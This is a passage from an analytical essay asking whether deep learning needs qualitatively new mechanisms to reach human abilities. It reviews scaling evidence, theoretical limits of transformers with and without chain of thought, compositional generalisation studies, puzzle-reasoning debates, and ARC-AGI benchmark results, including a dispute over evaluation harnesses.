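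The two factors multiply to about 44 over six years, or just under twofold a year, well short of threefold or sixfold. The experiments used at most 10^19 operations and no reinforcement learning, so they would miss both secret improvements and any that work only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a design that saves 10% at 10^20 operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. Such a gain requires both scale and better algorithms, so dividing the credit between them is somewhat arbitrary.

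Scale also helps researchers find better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45, counting only the computing power used for experiments. In this model, ten times the computing power with the same labour would make progress 2.8 times as fast. The exponents are rough guesses, but Kaplan likewise calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The record counts against the idea that developers only had to build bigger machines, but progress might have been much slower without them.

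### Scaling, evolution and paradigm shifts

*From AGI to ASI* describes four routes from AGI to superintelligence: scaling, paradigm shifts, groups of cooperating agents, and AI that improves AI. Scaling means giving systems of the present design more computing power, data and weights. Paradigm shifts are completely new architectures or training procedures, which might involve spiking neurons, analogue hardware or pretraining by reinforcement learning. They differ from evolutions, which extend the present design with features such as working memory, almost unlimited context or continual learning.

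According to the report, there is fairly broad agreement that the present design will not reach human-level AGI and will probably have to evolve. This roughly supports the weak reading of the mechanism claim, while the strong reading would require a paradigm shift. The match isn't exact, because pretraining by reinforcement learning could keep both transformers and gradient descent, and so would support only the weak reading, and analogue hardware might run the same algorithms as today's chips.

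One weakness of this scheme is that a paradigm shift can turn into an evolution simply by becoming popular, because a topic counts as an evolution partly when many researchers already work on it with the largest models. According to the report, true paradigm shifts are also nearly impossible to forecast and will probably come in response to a ceiling on the current approach. It is hard to tell in advance whether such a ceiling exists, though the renewed fall in pretraining error suggests that developers had not reached one in 2026.

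More computing power is also a poor substitute for a good method on some problems. *From AGI to ASI* points out that brute-force search fails in almost every realistic domain, including chess, because the possibilities multiply too fast. If each extra step of a plan multiplies the options by 30, ten times the computing power isn't enough to search even one step further. Programs succeeded by learning which options to ignore. Supporters of scaling can answer that large networks learn these shortcuts from data, as AlphaZero did, but their argument then depends on how well networks learn.

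### The general case against scaling

Sceptics object more generally that a network can predict text well in many ways. It might rely on an enormous collection of shallow rules that work on familiar text and fail elsewhere. More data would then lower its error without giving it the understanding that people use. Supporters reply that text is too varied for shallow rules to work indefinitely. For example, to complete sums like "32 + 44 =" correctly for any pair of numbers, a network eventually does best by learning to add.

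"Eventually" is the weak point in that reply. A network that learns addition only after seeing nearly every sum gains little, since a rule is useful mainly for cases one hasn't seen. The disagreement is therefore largely about how far networks generalise from limited data, and low error on familiar text doesn't resolve it. Marcus's networks, which learned to copy even numbers but failed on odd ones, are an extreme example of what sceptics fear. Models that solve unfamiliar puzzles are evidence against their view.

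Another objection is that the task a system trains on limits the abilities it can develop. Predicting the next word is very different from doing science, so practice at one may not produce the other. Supporters of scaling answer that human brains developed through rewards such as food and sex, and people still do science. But other animals pursue the same rewards and don't do science, so something about the learner must matter too. The example leaves open whether that is its size or its design.

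Some sceptics argue instead that thought needs variables and structured rules, whereas a network is a fixed circuit. Supporters respond that a human brain is also a finite network, so an argument that applies equally to brains must be wrong. The comparison with brains is a good test for many sweeping arguments about neural networks, but it doesn't show that training will find the right circuit. The learning procedure determines which circuits a network ends up with, and brains probably don't learn by gradient descent. An architecture might therefore be able to represent a general rule that its training never finds. So sceptics have to show either that transformers can't represent the rule or that gradient descent won't find it at any realistic scale.

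## What transformers can and cannot compute in principle

Theorists have proved limits on what transformers can represent, whatever their weights, when they answer without intermediate steps. Most of these limits disappear when the model can write out such steps, so the sceptics' case now depends more on which solutions training can find.

### Depth and a row of cups

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row with a ball under C. Someone swaps the first and third cups, then the third and fifth, then the second and third. The row goes from ABCDE to CBADE, then CBEDA, then CEBDA, so the ball ends up in the first position. Each swap starts from the result of the previous one, so following them one at a time takes as many steps as there are swaps.

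A team can do it faster. One member works out the combined effect of swaps 1 and 2 while another does 3 and 4, and so on, and in the next round they combine those results in pairs. Ten rounds are enough for 1,000 swaps and twenty for a million. But the number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, and nobody knows how to stop it growing. (With four cups or fewer, an algebraic shortcut does this.)

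Rounds correspond to the depth of a circuit, which is the number of layers of simple units a signal passes through. TC0 is the class of problems solvable by circuits of threshold units (like the yes-or-no unit in the first section) whose depth stays the same however long the input is. The number of units may grow with the input, but no faster than a fixed power of its length.

A transformer also has a fixed number of layers. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) explains that a transformer that answers immediately after reading its input can solve only problems in TC0. According to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results on transformers without a chain of thought support the same conclusion. If TC0 excludes the cup problem, as complexity theorists generally believe, no transformer can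 follow an unlimited number of swaps in one pass, whatever its weights. *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives another example: deciding whether any path connects two points in a network.

The limit on cups hardly matters in practice, because it concerns inputs of unbounded length. A model with 100 layers that used three of them for each round could combine 2^33 swaps, or more than eight billion, which is far more than any context window holds. The limit is more serious for problems that nobody knows how to split into parts that can be solved at the same time, such as working out whether a conclusion follows from a long list of if–then rules. The number of rounds needed for that problem may grow almost as fast as the list.

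### What a chain of thought adds

With a chain of thought, the model can write down the row of cups after every swap. Each line depends only on the previous line and one swap, so a few layers can produce it, and 1,000 swaps take 1,000 lines. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how a transformer's power grows with the number of intermediate steps it may write for an input of length n. The last row of the table comes from *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*.

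| Steps written before answering | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Slightly more at best |
| About n | Anything that means keeping track of a fixed set of states, including the cups |
| About n² | Also whether a route of one-way links joins two points |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |
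| No limit | Everything that any computer can solve |

The proof shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer in which a head moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes a token that records the new symbol, the machine's state and the direction of the move. To take the next step, it needs the symbol under the head, so it adds up the past moves to get the head's position and looks up the last symbol written there.

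The difficulty is that attention produces averages. After i steps it gives x/i instead of x, so the same position looks different at different times. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by forming the list (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i) and scaling it to length 1, which gives

(x, 1, −x, −1) / √(2x² + 2).

The i cancels out. Multiplying two such lists entry by entry and adding the results gives exactly 1 when the positions are the same and less than 1 when they differ, so attention can pick out the right earlier steps.

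This construction uses an idealised transformer that attends only to the best matches and whose numbers become more precise as the text gets longer. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Li and colleagues found that a chain of thought lets a shallow transformer solve inherently serial problems even with fixed precision. A polynomial number of steps can also mean a great deal of text. At n² steps, an input of 10,000 tokens needs 100 million tokens of working, and Merrill and Sabharwal think that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical.

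The theorem also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that gradient descent will find them.

### The systematicity argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument is the classic reason to doubt that training will find general rules. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) reconstruct it in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* with sentences like "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" and "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". Anyone who understands one also understands the other, and a theory of the mind should explain why.

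A symbolic system that can represent a sentence relating Ann, Bill and Claire can also represent the same sentence with the names rearranged. It stores the first sentence as a three-place relation, I(a, b, c), so it already has every part it needs for the second, I(b, c, a). A neural network may store the whole first sentence as one pattern, without separate parts for Ann, Bill and Claire, so it is not guaranteed to be able to represent the second. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that neural networks could at most describe how the brain's hardware runs a symbolic system.

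Their objection was that networks aren't guaranteed to behave systematically, not that they can't. Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine a language with only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A list of the four would handle this language perfectly, but it wouldn't explain why every speaker knows all four and no others. That is a serious gap in a theory of the human mind. But the mechanism claim is about what machines can do, so the missing guarantee matters here only if it leads to actual failures.

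Some researchers also dispute how systematic people are by nature. McClelland argued in *Capturing advanced human cognitive abilities with deep neural networks* (2022) that the systematic thought of logic and mathematics is a cultural invention that people learn at school, and that networks need similar schooling. But McClelland suspected that networks would also need several new architectural ideas to pursue goals as people do.

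### Testing networks on new combinations

Lake and Baroni (2017) tested the argument in *Generalization without Systematicity* by training recurrent networks to translate commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. After training on a random 80% of the 20,910 possible commands, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. They then trained networks on "jump" only by itself, and on "walk", "run" and "look" in every combination. The best network got 1.2% of the new commands with "jump" right. Accuracy reached 38.3% when training included eight combined "jump" commands and 88.4% when it included 32. A person who knows "jump" and "walk twice" could presumably understand "jump twice" without any such examples.

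Six years later, the same researchers reported success with an ordinary transformer of about 1.4 million weights. *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) changed the training tasks instead of the architecture. The network practised on 100,000 episodes, each with its own miniature language in which some invented words stood for colours and others for operations such as "repeat three times". In each episode it saw up to 14 examples and had to interpret new phrases with its weights fixed. On a language kept back for testing, 82.4% of its sampled answers were correct, compared with 80.7% for people. A variant of the method cut the error rate on the "jump" test from 99.27% to 0.22%, but it still failed completely when the test required longer outputs or new kinds of sentence structure.

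Later tests found odd gaps in what the network had learned. Goodale and Mascarenhas gave it 100 random phrases from the same test language and varied which words stood for which colours. It got 51 phrases right every time and 25 wrong every time. It could learn a word meaning "repeat n times" for any n from 2 to 8, the range it was trained on, but not for 1 or 9. When they trained a new network without n = 4, it couldn't reliably repeat something four times.

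The most striking failure occurs well within the range of the training tasks. In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) showed a retrained copy of the transformer examples of two rules, f and g, and asked it to apply f, g and f in turn. It got none of these queries right, but when they asked for the inner part and the final application separately, it got both right 98.8% of the time.

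Willkomm and colleagues conclude that Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge remains open, which is correct as a point about guarantees. But this network has to give its final answer without writing out intermediate steps. Its accuracy on the parts implies that it would get almost all of these queries right if it could write down the inner result and then apply the last rule to it. A model would still have to learn to split up the problem, which reinforcement learning on chains of thought encourages.

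Other recent experiments suggest that much of the weakness comes from uniform training data. In a common test, phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects during training, and the network then has to interpret "The pizza in the oven burned", where such a phrase is the subject. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, found that transformers handle this better after seeing more ways of building noun phrases. Variety helped as much with new structures as with new words, so they reject the view that transformers are inherently bad at structure. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) similarly found that a wider range of concepts helped with images, while more examples of the same few combinations did not solve the problem.

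These networks are tiny, and none was trained on the varied text that a chatbot learns from. Goodale and Mascarenhas note that GPT-4 scored only 58% on Lake and Baroni's task, but GPT-4 dates from 2023, before developers trained models to reason at length.

### "Faith and Fate"

In "Faith and Fate" (2023), Dziri and colleagues tested whether large language models can carry out procedures with many dependent steps. One task was to choose numbers from a list to get the largest total without choosing any two neighbours. For the list 3, 2, 5, 10, 7, the best totals after each number are 3, 3, 8, 13 and 15. Each is the larger of the previous total and the new number plus the total two steps back. The answer is 15, from choosing 3, 5 and 7.

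GPT-4 did worse on problems with longer chains of dependent steps. Dziri and colleagues argued that transformers match fragments of solutions from their training data instead of learning a general procedure, and that errors will compound as problems grow.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) repeats the list task with the procedure written out in the prompt. Accuracy still fell as the list got longer, but it followed the curve expected from small random errors at each step. This suggests that models follow the right procedure but execute it imperfectly. Similarly, people who understand multiplication make more mistakes in their heads when the numbers have more digits.

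### "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested models trained to reason at length, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on four puzzles of adjustable size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never places a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2^n − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n clients and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no client may be with another client's agent unless their own agent is present.

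Accuracy fell to zero on every puzzle beyond a certain size. Near that point, the models also began to use fewer reasoning tokens as the puzzles got harder, although they were well under their 64,000-token limit. Giving the models the algorithm did not help. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted these results as a fundamental limit on how these models reason.

The most damaging reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment that Lawsen credits largely to the AI model Claude Opus. It points out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, yet the test included such cases and marked every answer to them as a failure. The results at those sizes provide no evidence about the models. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also criticises the test for including unsolvable cases.

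Lawsen's objection about output length is less convincing. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit fits the solution for 12 disks (4,095 moves) but not 13. Most models failed before nine disks, where the full list of 511 moves takes only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen replies that models stop before they run out of room, and quotes one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". That may explain some of the failures, but a model that stops early has still not completed the task, even if it could have.

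Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks. They did very well, using fewer than 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials to measure their accuracy precisely. The Hanoi program is a standard textbook exercise, so the models may have remembered it instead of working it out. *A model of errors in transformers* guards against remembered solutions by labelling the disks in random order. Accuracy still collapsed on long lists of moves, and the curve again fitted small errors accumulating. Such errors would also explain why supplying the algorithm didn't help, since a model can still make them while following it.

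Some newer models still have this problem. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (April 2026) reports limits on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, in models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. The newer GPT-6 Astra solves nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems, which require long chains of dependent reasoning, so the collapse on puzzles did not reflect a general limit on reasoning. Models may still collapse when they have to write out thousands of routine moves without a tool.

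### A proof that learning human behaviour is impossible

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues made the most sweeping claim of all in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024). They announced a formal proof that creating human-like cognition is computationally intractable, meaning that the time required grows too fast for any computer to keep up. They therefore regard any AI system that people build soon as at best a "decoy". The argument has five steps:

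1. An engineer wants a program that behaves as people do. The engineer may use any learning method and can draw examples of situations paired with human behaviour.
2. The standard is low. The program has a maximum length and only has to choose a suitable behaviour somewhat more often than chance, and the method only has to find such a program some of the time.
3. Another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, is already known to be intractable. Given a source of labelled examples, one has to decide whether a short program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than guessing.
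4. A method that met the low standard could solve Perfect-vs-Chance. One would run it on those examples and see whether the resulting program beat chance.
5. No such method can therefore exist, unless it takes an impossibly long time.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that the fourth step fails. The engineer's method only has to work on examples of human behaviour, but this step applies it to examples from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. These sources include cryptographic functions, whose output is deliberately scrambled. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on such data. The proof therefore establishes only that no method learns everything, which was already well known.

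Guerzhoy shows the problem with the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with "labels for photographs". The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that networks can't learn to classify photographs, which they have done since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

The proof could be repaired if human behaviour contained patterns as hard to learn as scrambled data. People can follow some algorithms that are very hard to infer from their outputs. But they usually need pen and paper to do so, and learning may become easy if the training data include the written steps. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that human behaviour is unlearnable.

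Even a sound version of the proof would give little support to the claim that qualitatively new mechanisms are needed. The proof covers every way of learning from data, so it would also rule out any replacement for deep learning that learned from examples of human behaviour.

### Which barriers survive

With an unlimited chain of thought, a transformer can in principle carry out any computation. So if a computer could carry out human thought, some transformer could represent any given human ability. An argument that computers could not do this would apply to every computer program, not just transformers.

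Real models have finite context windows, so they can run out of room for their intermediate steps. Files outside the network can serve as the Turing machine's tape, and a program can produce a million Tower of Hanoi moves without error. A harness can also store the state of a puzzle and prompt the model for one move at a time, as in one setup in *LEAD* (2026), so that the model never has to process a long history.

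Transformers still face a limit on how quickly they can solve some problems. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* describes work that calculates the minimum amount of chain of thought various problems require, and training cannot lower that minimum without a change in architecture. This could matter for abilities that leave no time to write anything down, such as catching a ball, if they involve long chains of dependent steps, though nobody has shown that they do.

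For the strong reading of the mechanism claim to hold, there must therefore be some human ability that a transformer could have with the right weights but couldn't learn by gradient descent at any realistic scale, even with varied data and feedback on intermediate steps. No theorem proves that such an ability exists or rules it out. Lake and Baroni's "jump" test looked like an example in 2017, until they changed the training tasks and a standard transformer passed it.

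## Adapting to unfamiliar problems: the ARC-AGI tests

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a test meant to keep systems from preparing by practicing on similar tasks, as Lake and Baroni's transformer later did. Its puzzles are easy for people, and each has its own rule, so practice on some should help little with the others. Chollet didn't expect networks to solve them just by growing larger, so the scores since then are the clearest test so far of the claim that deep learning needs qualitatively new mechanisms.

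### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet's 2019 paper "On the Measure of Intelligence" argues that skill is a poor sign of intelligence, because programmers can write it into a system or buy it with unlimited practice. It defines intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Priors are what the system knows before it starts, whether from evolution or from a programmer. Experience is the data and practice it then gets. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that goes beyond what this practice could have taught. Leaving out some weights for the importance of each task, the definition is roughly

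intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)].

Suppose two students get full marks in an exam after the same amount of study, but one of them had practised on the exam questions. The generalisation difficulty for that student was zero, so their mark is no evidence of intelligence. Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because Chollet defines them by the shortest programs that solve each task, and no general method can find those.

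The puzzles approximate the definition by requiring only "core knowledge" that nearly everyone has, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, and by giving only a few pairs of grids, before and after some change. In this small made-up example, each digit stands for a colour and 0 for an empty cell.

```
Pair 1              Pair 2              Test
2 0 0     0 0 0     0 4 0     0 0 0     5 0 6     ? ? ?
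0 0 3  →  0 0 0     0 7 0  →  0 4 0     0 0 0  →  ? ? ?
0 0 0     2 0 3     0 0 1     0 7 1     8 0 0     ? ? ?
```

Both pairs fit the rule that each coloured cell falls until it reaches the bottom row or lands on another coloured cell. The first pair alone would also fit a simpler rule, that colours move to the bottom row, but in the second pair the 4 stops on top of the 7. In the test grid, the 5 lands on the 8 and the 6 falls to the bottom row, so the rows of the answer, from top to bottom, are 0 0 0, 5 0 0 and 8 0 6.

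Real puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds on a puzzle from the original set, ARC-AGI-1, and about 300 seconds on one from ARC-AGI-2. The second set came out in March 2025, and its puzzles usually combine several rules. Chollet co-founded the foundation, which runs the tests and an annual competition.

### What raised the scores on ARC-AGI-1 and 2

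The program that won the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of a hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles without deep learning. It tried combinations of hand-written operations, such as rotating a grid or making cells fall, until one fitted all the examples. Language models did much worse. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2024), Chollet noted that their score rose only from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o four years later.

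Two techniques ended this plateau in 2024. Entrants to that year's competition reached 53.5% with test-time training, which briefly trains the network on each puzzle's examples before it answers. In December, OpenAI's o3, one of the first models to learn long reasoning through reinforcement learning, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had included the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in o3's training, but the test used different puzzles.

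Scores fell again on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports a score of 3.0% for o3 in May 2025 and describes anything below 5% as probably noise. That year's competition winner scored 24% by training a small network on synthetic puzzles and adding test-time training. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the refinement loop as the year's defining theme. In such a loop, a system proposes a solution to one puzzle, checks it against the examples and revises it. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed GPT-6.2 at 95.8%. The best competition entry, which had to run offline on limited hardware, scored 91.25% on hidden puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

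This history fits the weak reading of the mechanism claim unusually well. Progress stalled while developers mostly enlarged pretraining, then resumed when they added a new training signal and let models reason longer before answering. But both additions are already part of current methods, so the history doesn't show that matching the remaining human abilities requires anything further. Test-time training is a more radical change because it adjusts a model's weights during use, but it doesn't seem to have been necessary for the frontier models.

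The foundation suspects that some of the later gains came from overfitting. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of repetitions, little in a hidden set of the same kind is unfamiliar to the model. As evidence, the foundation cites the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which called the digit 3 green and the digit 6 magenta. These are the standard ARC colours, but the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the test.

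### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games, 110 of them hidden. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, then presses one of a few keys or selects a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so reflexes don't matter. A player might press a key, see a block slide, find that it stops at grey cells, and guess that the block belongs in an outline of the same shape.

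Each game has at least six levels. The first is a tutorial, and later ones combine what the earlier ones taught. To keep the games distinct, the designers treat two as too similar if one program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate solutions.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes, as a measure of how much experience it needs. If a typical successful person completes a level in h actions and the AI takes a, then

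level score = (h/a)²,

with a cap slightly above 100%. Taking twice as many actions as the person therefore earns 25%, and the software stops the AI at five times as many. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21, so clearing only the first level at human pace earns 1/21, or about 5%. A model that managed this in one game out of ten would score about 0.5% overall, which was the best result in March.

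The human baseline comes from about 500 members of the public, who played at a test centre in San Francisco and saw each game only once. The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two people finished each one. In the data from ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, players finished every level in 145 (42%) of 342 attempts at the 25 public games. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. The number h is the median among people who completed the level, so matching it means matching a typical successful player, who may be much better than the average player.

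### From under 1% to 100%

Scores rose very little in the first months. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, a review of 160 replays, reported scores below 0.5% for both models. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reported a record score of 1.5%. The table shows results on the semi-private games, the hidden games that the foundation uses to test commercial models.

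| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | — |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | — |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | — | 99.1% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September figures for Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. For the later models, Faisal gives the standard scores from the foundation's December announcement, and ARC Prize lists the higher scores without naming the harness. The higher scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon match those Faisal gives for the harness that keeps reasoning, so in the table the higher scores for Fable and Carbon are assumed to come from that harness too.

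In the better harness, GPT-6 Astra also took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer on average. The foundation had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after AI learned to finish the games. It now finds that once frontier models work out a game's mechanics, they generally need about as few actions as people do.

### The harness dispute

The two harnesses differ in how much the model can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model could see recent moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn.

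OpenAI turned on two settings that its own products use. One keeps the model's reasoning, and the other, compaction, summarises the history when it gets too long. On the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with a sixth of the output. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48%. By that estimate, the model that had scored only 7.8% was not far behind an ordinary person on the easier games.

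Models of the same generation scored higher with more elaborate harnesses. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on the public games in a harness that required a prediction with every batch of moves. NVIDIA (2026) reported in August that its AVO system had raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%.

The foundation had a good reason to use a bare harness, since a harness can contain its designers' solutions. It had researchers build harnesses around three public games and then tested them on the others. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the model still scored 0% on another. However, OpenAI's two settings contain nothing about the games, and human players also remember their thoughts between moves. The foundation now reports both scores.

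*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) discusses the gap between Astra's two scores, but its title overstates the harness's role. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on easier games with the same two settings. Assuming it would have done no better on the hidden games, Astra's lead over it in the better harness was at least 60 points. In the standard harness, the lead was 55 points. Changing the harness raised Astra's score by 37 points, so the model mattered more.

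In the standard harness, Astra's score rose from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum. In the better harness, which retains memory, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every effort setting, including "none". At that setting the model should have little private reasoning to keep, so much of the gain probably comes from a usable record of the game itself.

### What closed the gap

The gap may have closed because the newer systems contain a new mechanism, because earlier tests had missed ability the models already had (an elicitation gap), or because developers did more of what they were already doing.

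Some of what Astra wrote looks like the symbolic thinking that critics of neural networks have long asked for. It made up a compact notation as it played. One plan, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is an ordered list of changes to two coloured mechanisms, and other notes record rules, positions and turn counts. In a different harness that let it run code, Astra wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs for combat and moving patrols, and a script that checked its predictions against what happened.

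These notes are text in the context window or in files, both of which current methods already include. So even if the notes supplied the symbols that some people think deep learning lacks, they didn't require a new mechanism. OpenAI could have added an undisclosed component to Astra, though that explanation became less likely when Google and Anthropic passed 97% within about ten weeks.

The competition provides better evidence, because its entries run offline on models whose weights anyone can inspect. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Frieder compressed to fit on a single graphics card. Each agent tries a short batch of actions, then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files that persist beyond the context window. The entry scored 75.56% on the competition's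 public leaderboard with no training on the test games. However, one of the submissions used weights improved by reinforcement learning, so practice at this type of task may have helped.

Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices, none decisive on its own. Another team, Tufa Labs, won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, according to Faisal. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* describes the team's June entry as a small open model that plays by writing and running Python. On ARC Prize's own list, the small commercial model Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 2.8%. The models differ, but a gap that large suggests that many low scores understate what small models can do.

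Researchers disagree about why the weaker systems did poorly. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) attributes their failures more to perception than to planning. The foundation replies, in effect, that Opus 4.6 could hardly have reached 97.1% on one game if it couldn't read the grid. However, a good harness may also make the grid easier to read.

AlexNot, a program without a neural network, gives some support to the view that a different mechanism is needed. Case and Danger describe it in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. It looks for the shortest program that reproduces a puzzle's examples by keeping a population of candidate programs, altering them at random and favouring those that are short and accurate. In the example above, "let every cell fall" would beat a list of the nine cells in each answer, because the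 list is longer and does not give the answer for the test grid.

AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time each, at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. Combined with the neural network that won in 2025, it reached 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. Symbolic search therefore adds something to a weak network and is astonishingly cheap. But large models exceed 90% without it, and Case and Danger have only sketched a version for ARC-AGI-3. They don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI either. (Small networks trained from scratch on ARC puzzles also do well for their size.)

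The evidence best supports a combination of a large elicitation gap and ordinary improvement in the models. OpenAI has not explained what made Astra so much better than Sol, and a change in training could have mattered as much as scale. Still, systems that appear to use only current methods now match successful human players at these games. Unless three companies are using the same undisclosed new mechanism, the strong version of the claim that deep learning needs qualitatively new mechanisms is false for this kind of adaptation.

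### Targeted training and closed worlds

That conclusion depends on whether the games were unfamiliar. A developer could generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because the software detects wins automatically. The foundation warned of this in April, but its account of Astra's results doesn't establish whether OpenAI trained Astra this way. If it did, the high score would still be an achievement of current methods, but a smaller one by Chollet's definition, because practice on similar games increases experience and reduces generalisation difficulty.

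Models do unevenly on the three tests, which gives some reason to doubt that the scores reflect a general ability to adapt. On ARC Prize's list, Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, has 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. If ARC-AGI-2 measured a general ability to adapt, the model should have done better on ARC-AGI-3, though a poor harness may explain part of the drop.

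However, the designers deliberately made the hidden games differ from the public ones. Models also cope with some new games not designed to test AI. OpenAI cites GPT-5.6 Sol beating a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ended. This is only moderately good evidence, because the internet has plenty of advice on the first *Slay the Spire*.

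Counting actions also leaves out most of the resources a model uses, including its reasoning, however long, and the text it read in pretraining, which Chollet's formula would count as experience. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for the 55 semi-private games, or about $340 each, whereas the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per attempt before bonuses. So Astra learns each game from less interaction than people need, but at a much higher price and after reading far more than any person has.

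*Guessing Without Momentum* (2026), an experiment with the same open model that Frieder used, argues that completing a level doesn't prove that the player found the right rule, because a wrong one may happen to work. This is a serious worry for weak players that clear one or two levels, but much less so for Astra, which finished nearly every game, including later levels that combine several rules, in about half the usual number of actions.

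The objection that limits the result most is about the format. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) complained that every ARC-AGI-1 puzzle has one correct answer and a simple rule, so a system can solve it without exploring. The games do require exploration, but ARC Prize concedes that their mechanics and goals are deterministic and closed-ended. If a key moves a block two cells once, it will do the same whenever the situation is the same, so a single experiment can settle a rule. A salesperson who sends two customers the same email may get opposite replies, and no screen announces that the level is over. (The foundation plans to aim its next test, ARC-AGI-4, at the invention of new ideas.)

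The games are also short. The designers aim for games that a person can finish within about 20 minutes, and nothing learned in one game is needed for the next. A model can therefore score 100% with fixed weights and good notes, even if it forgets everything when each game ends.

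## Learning on the job

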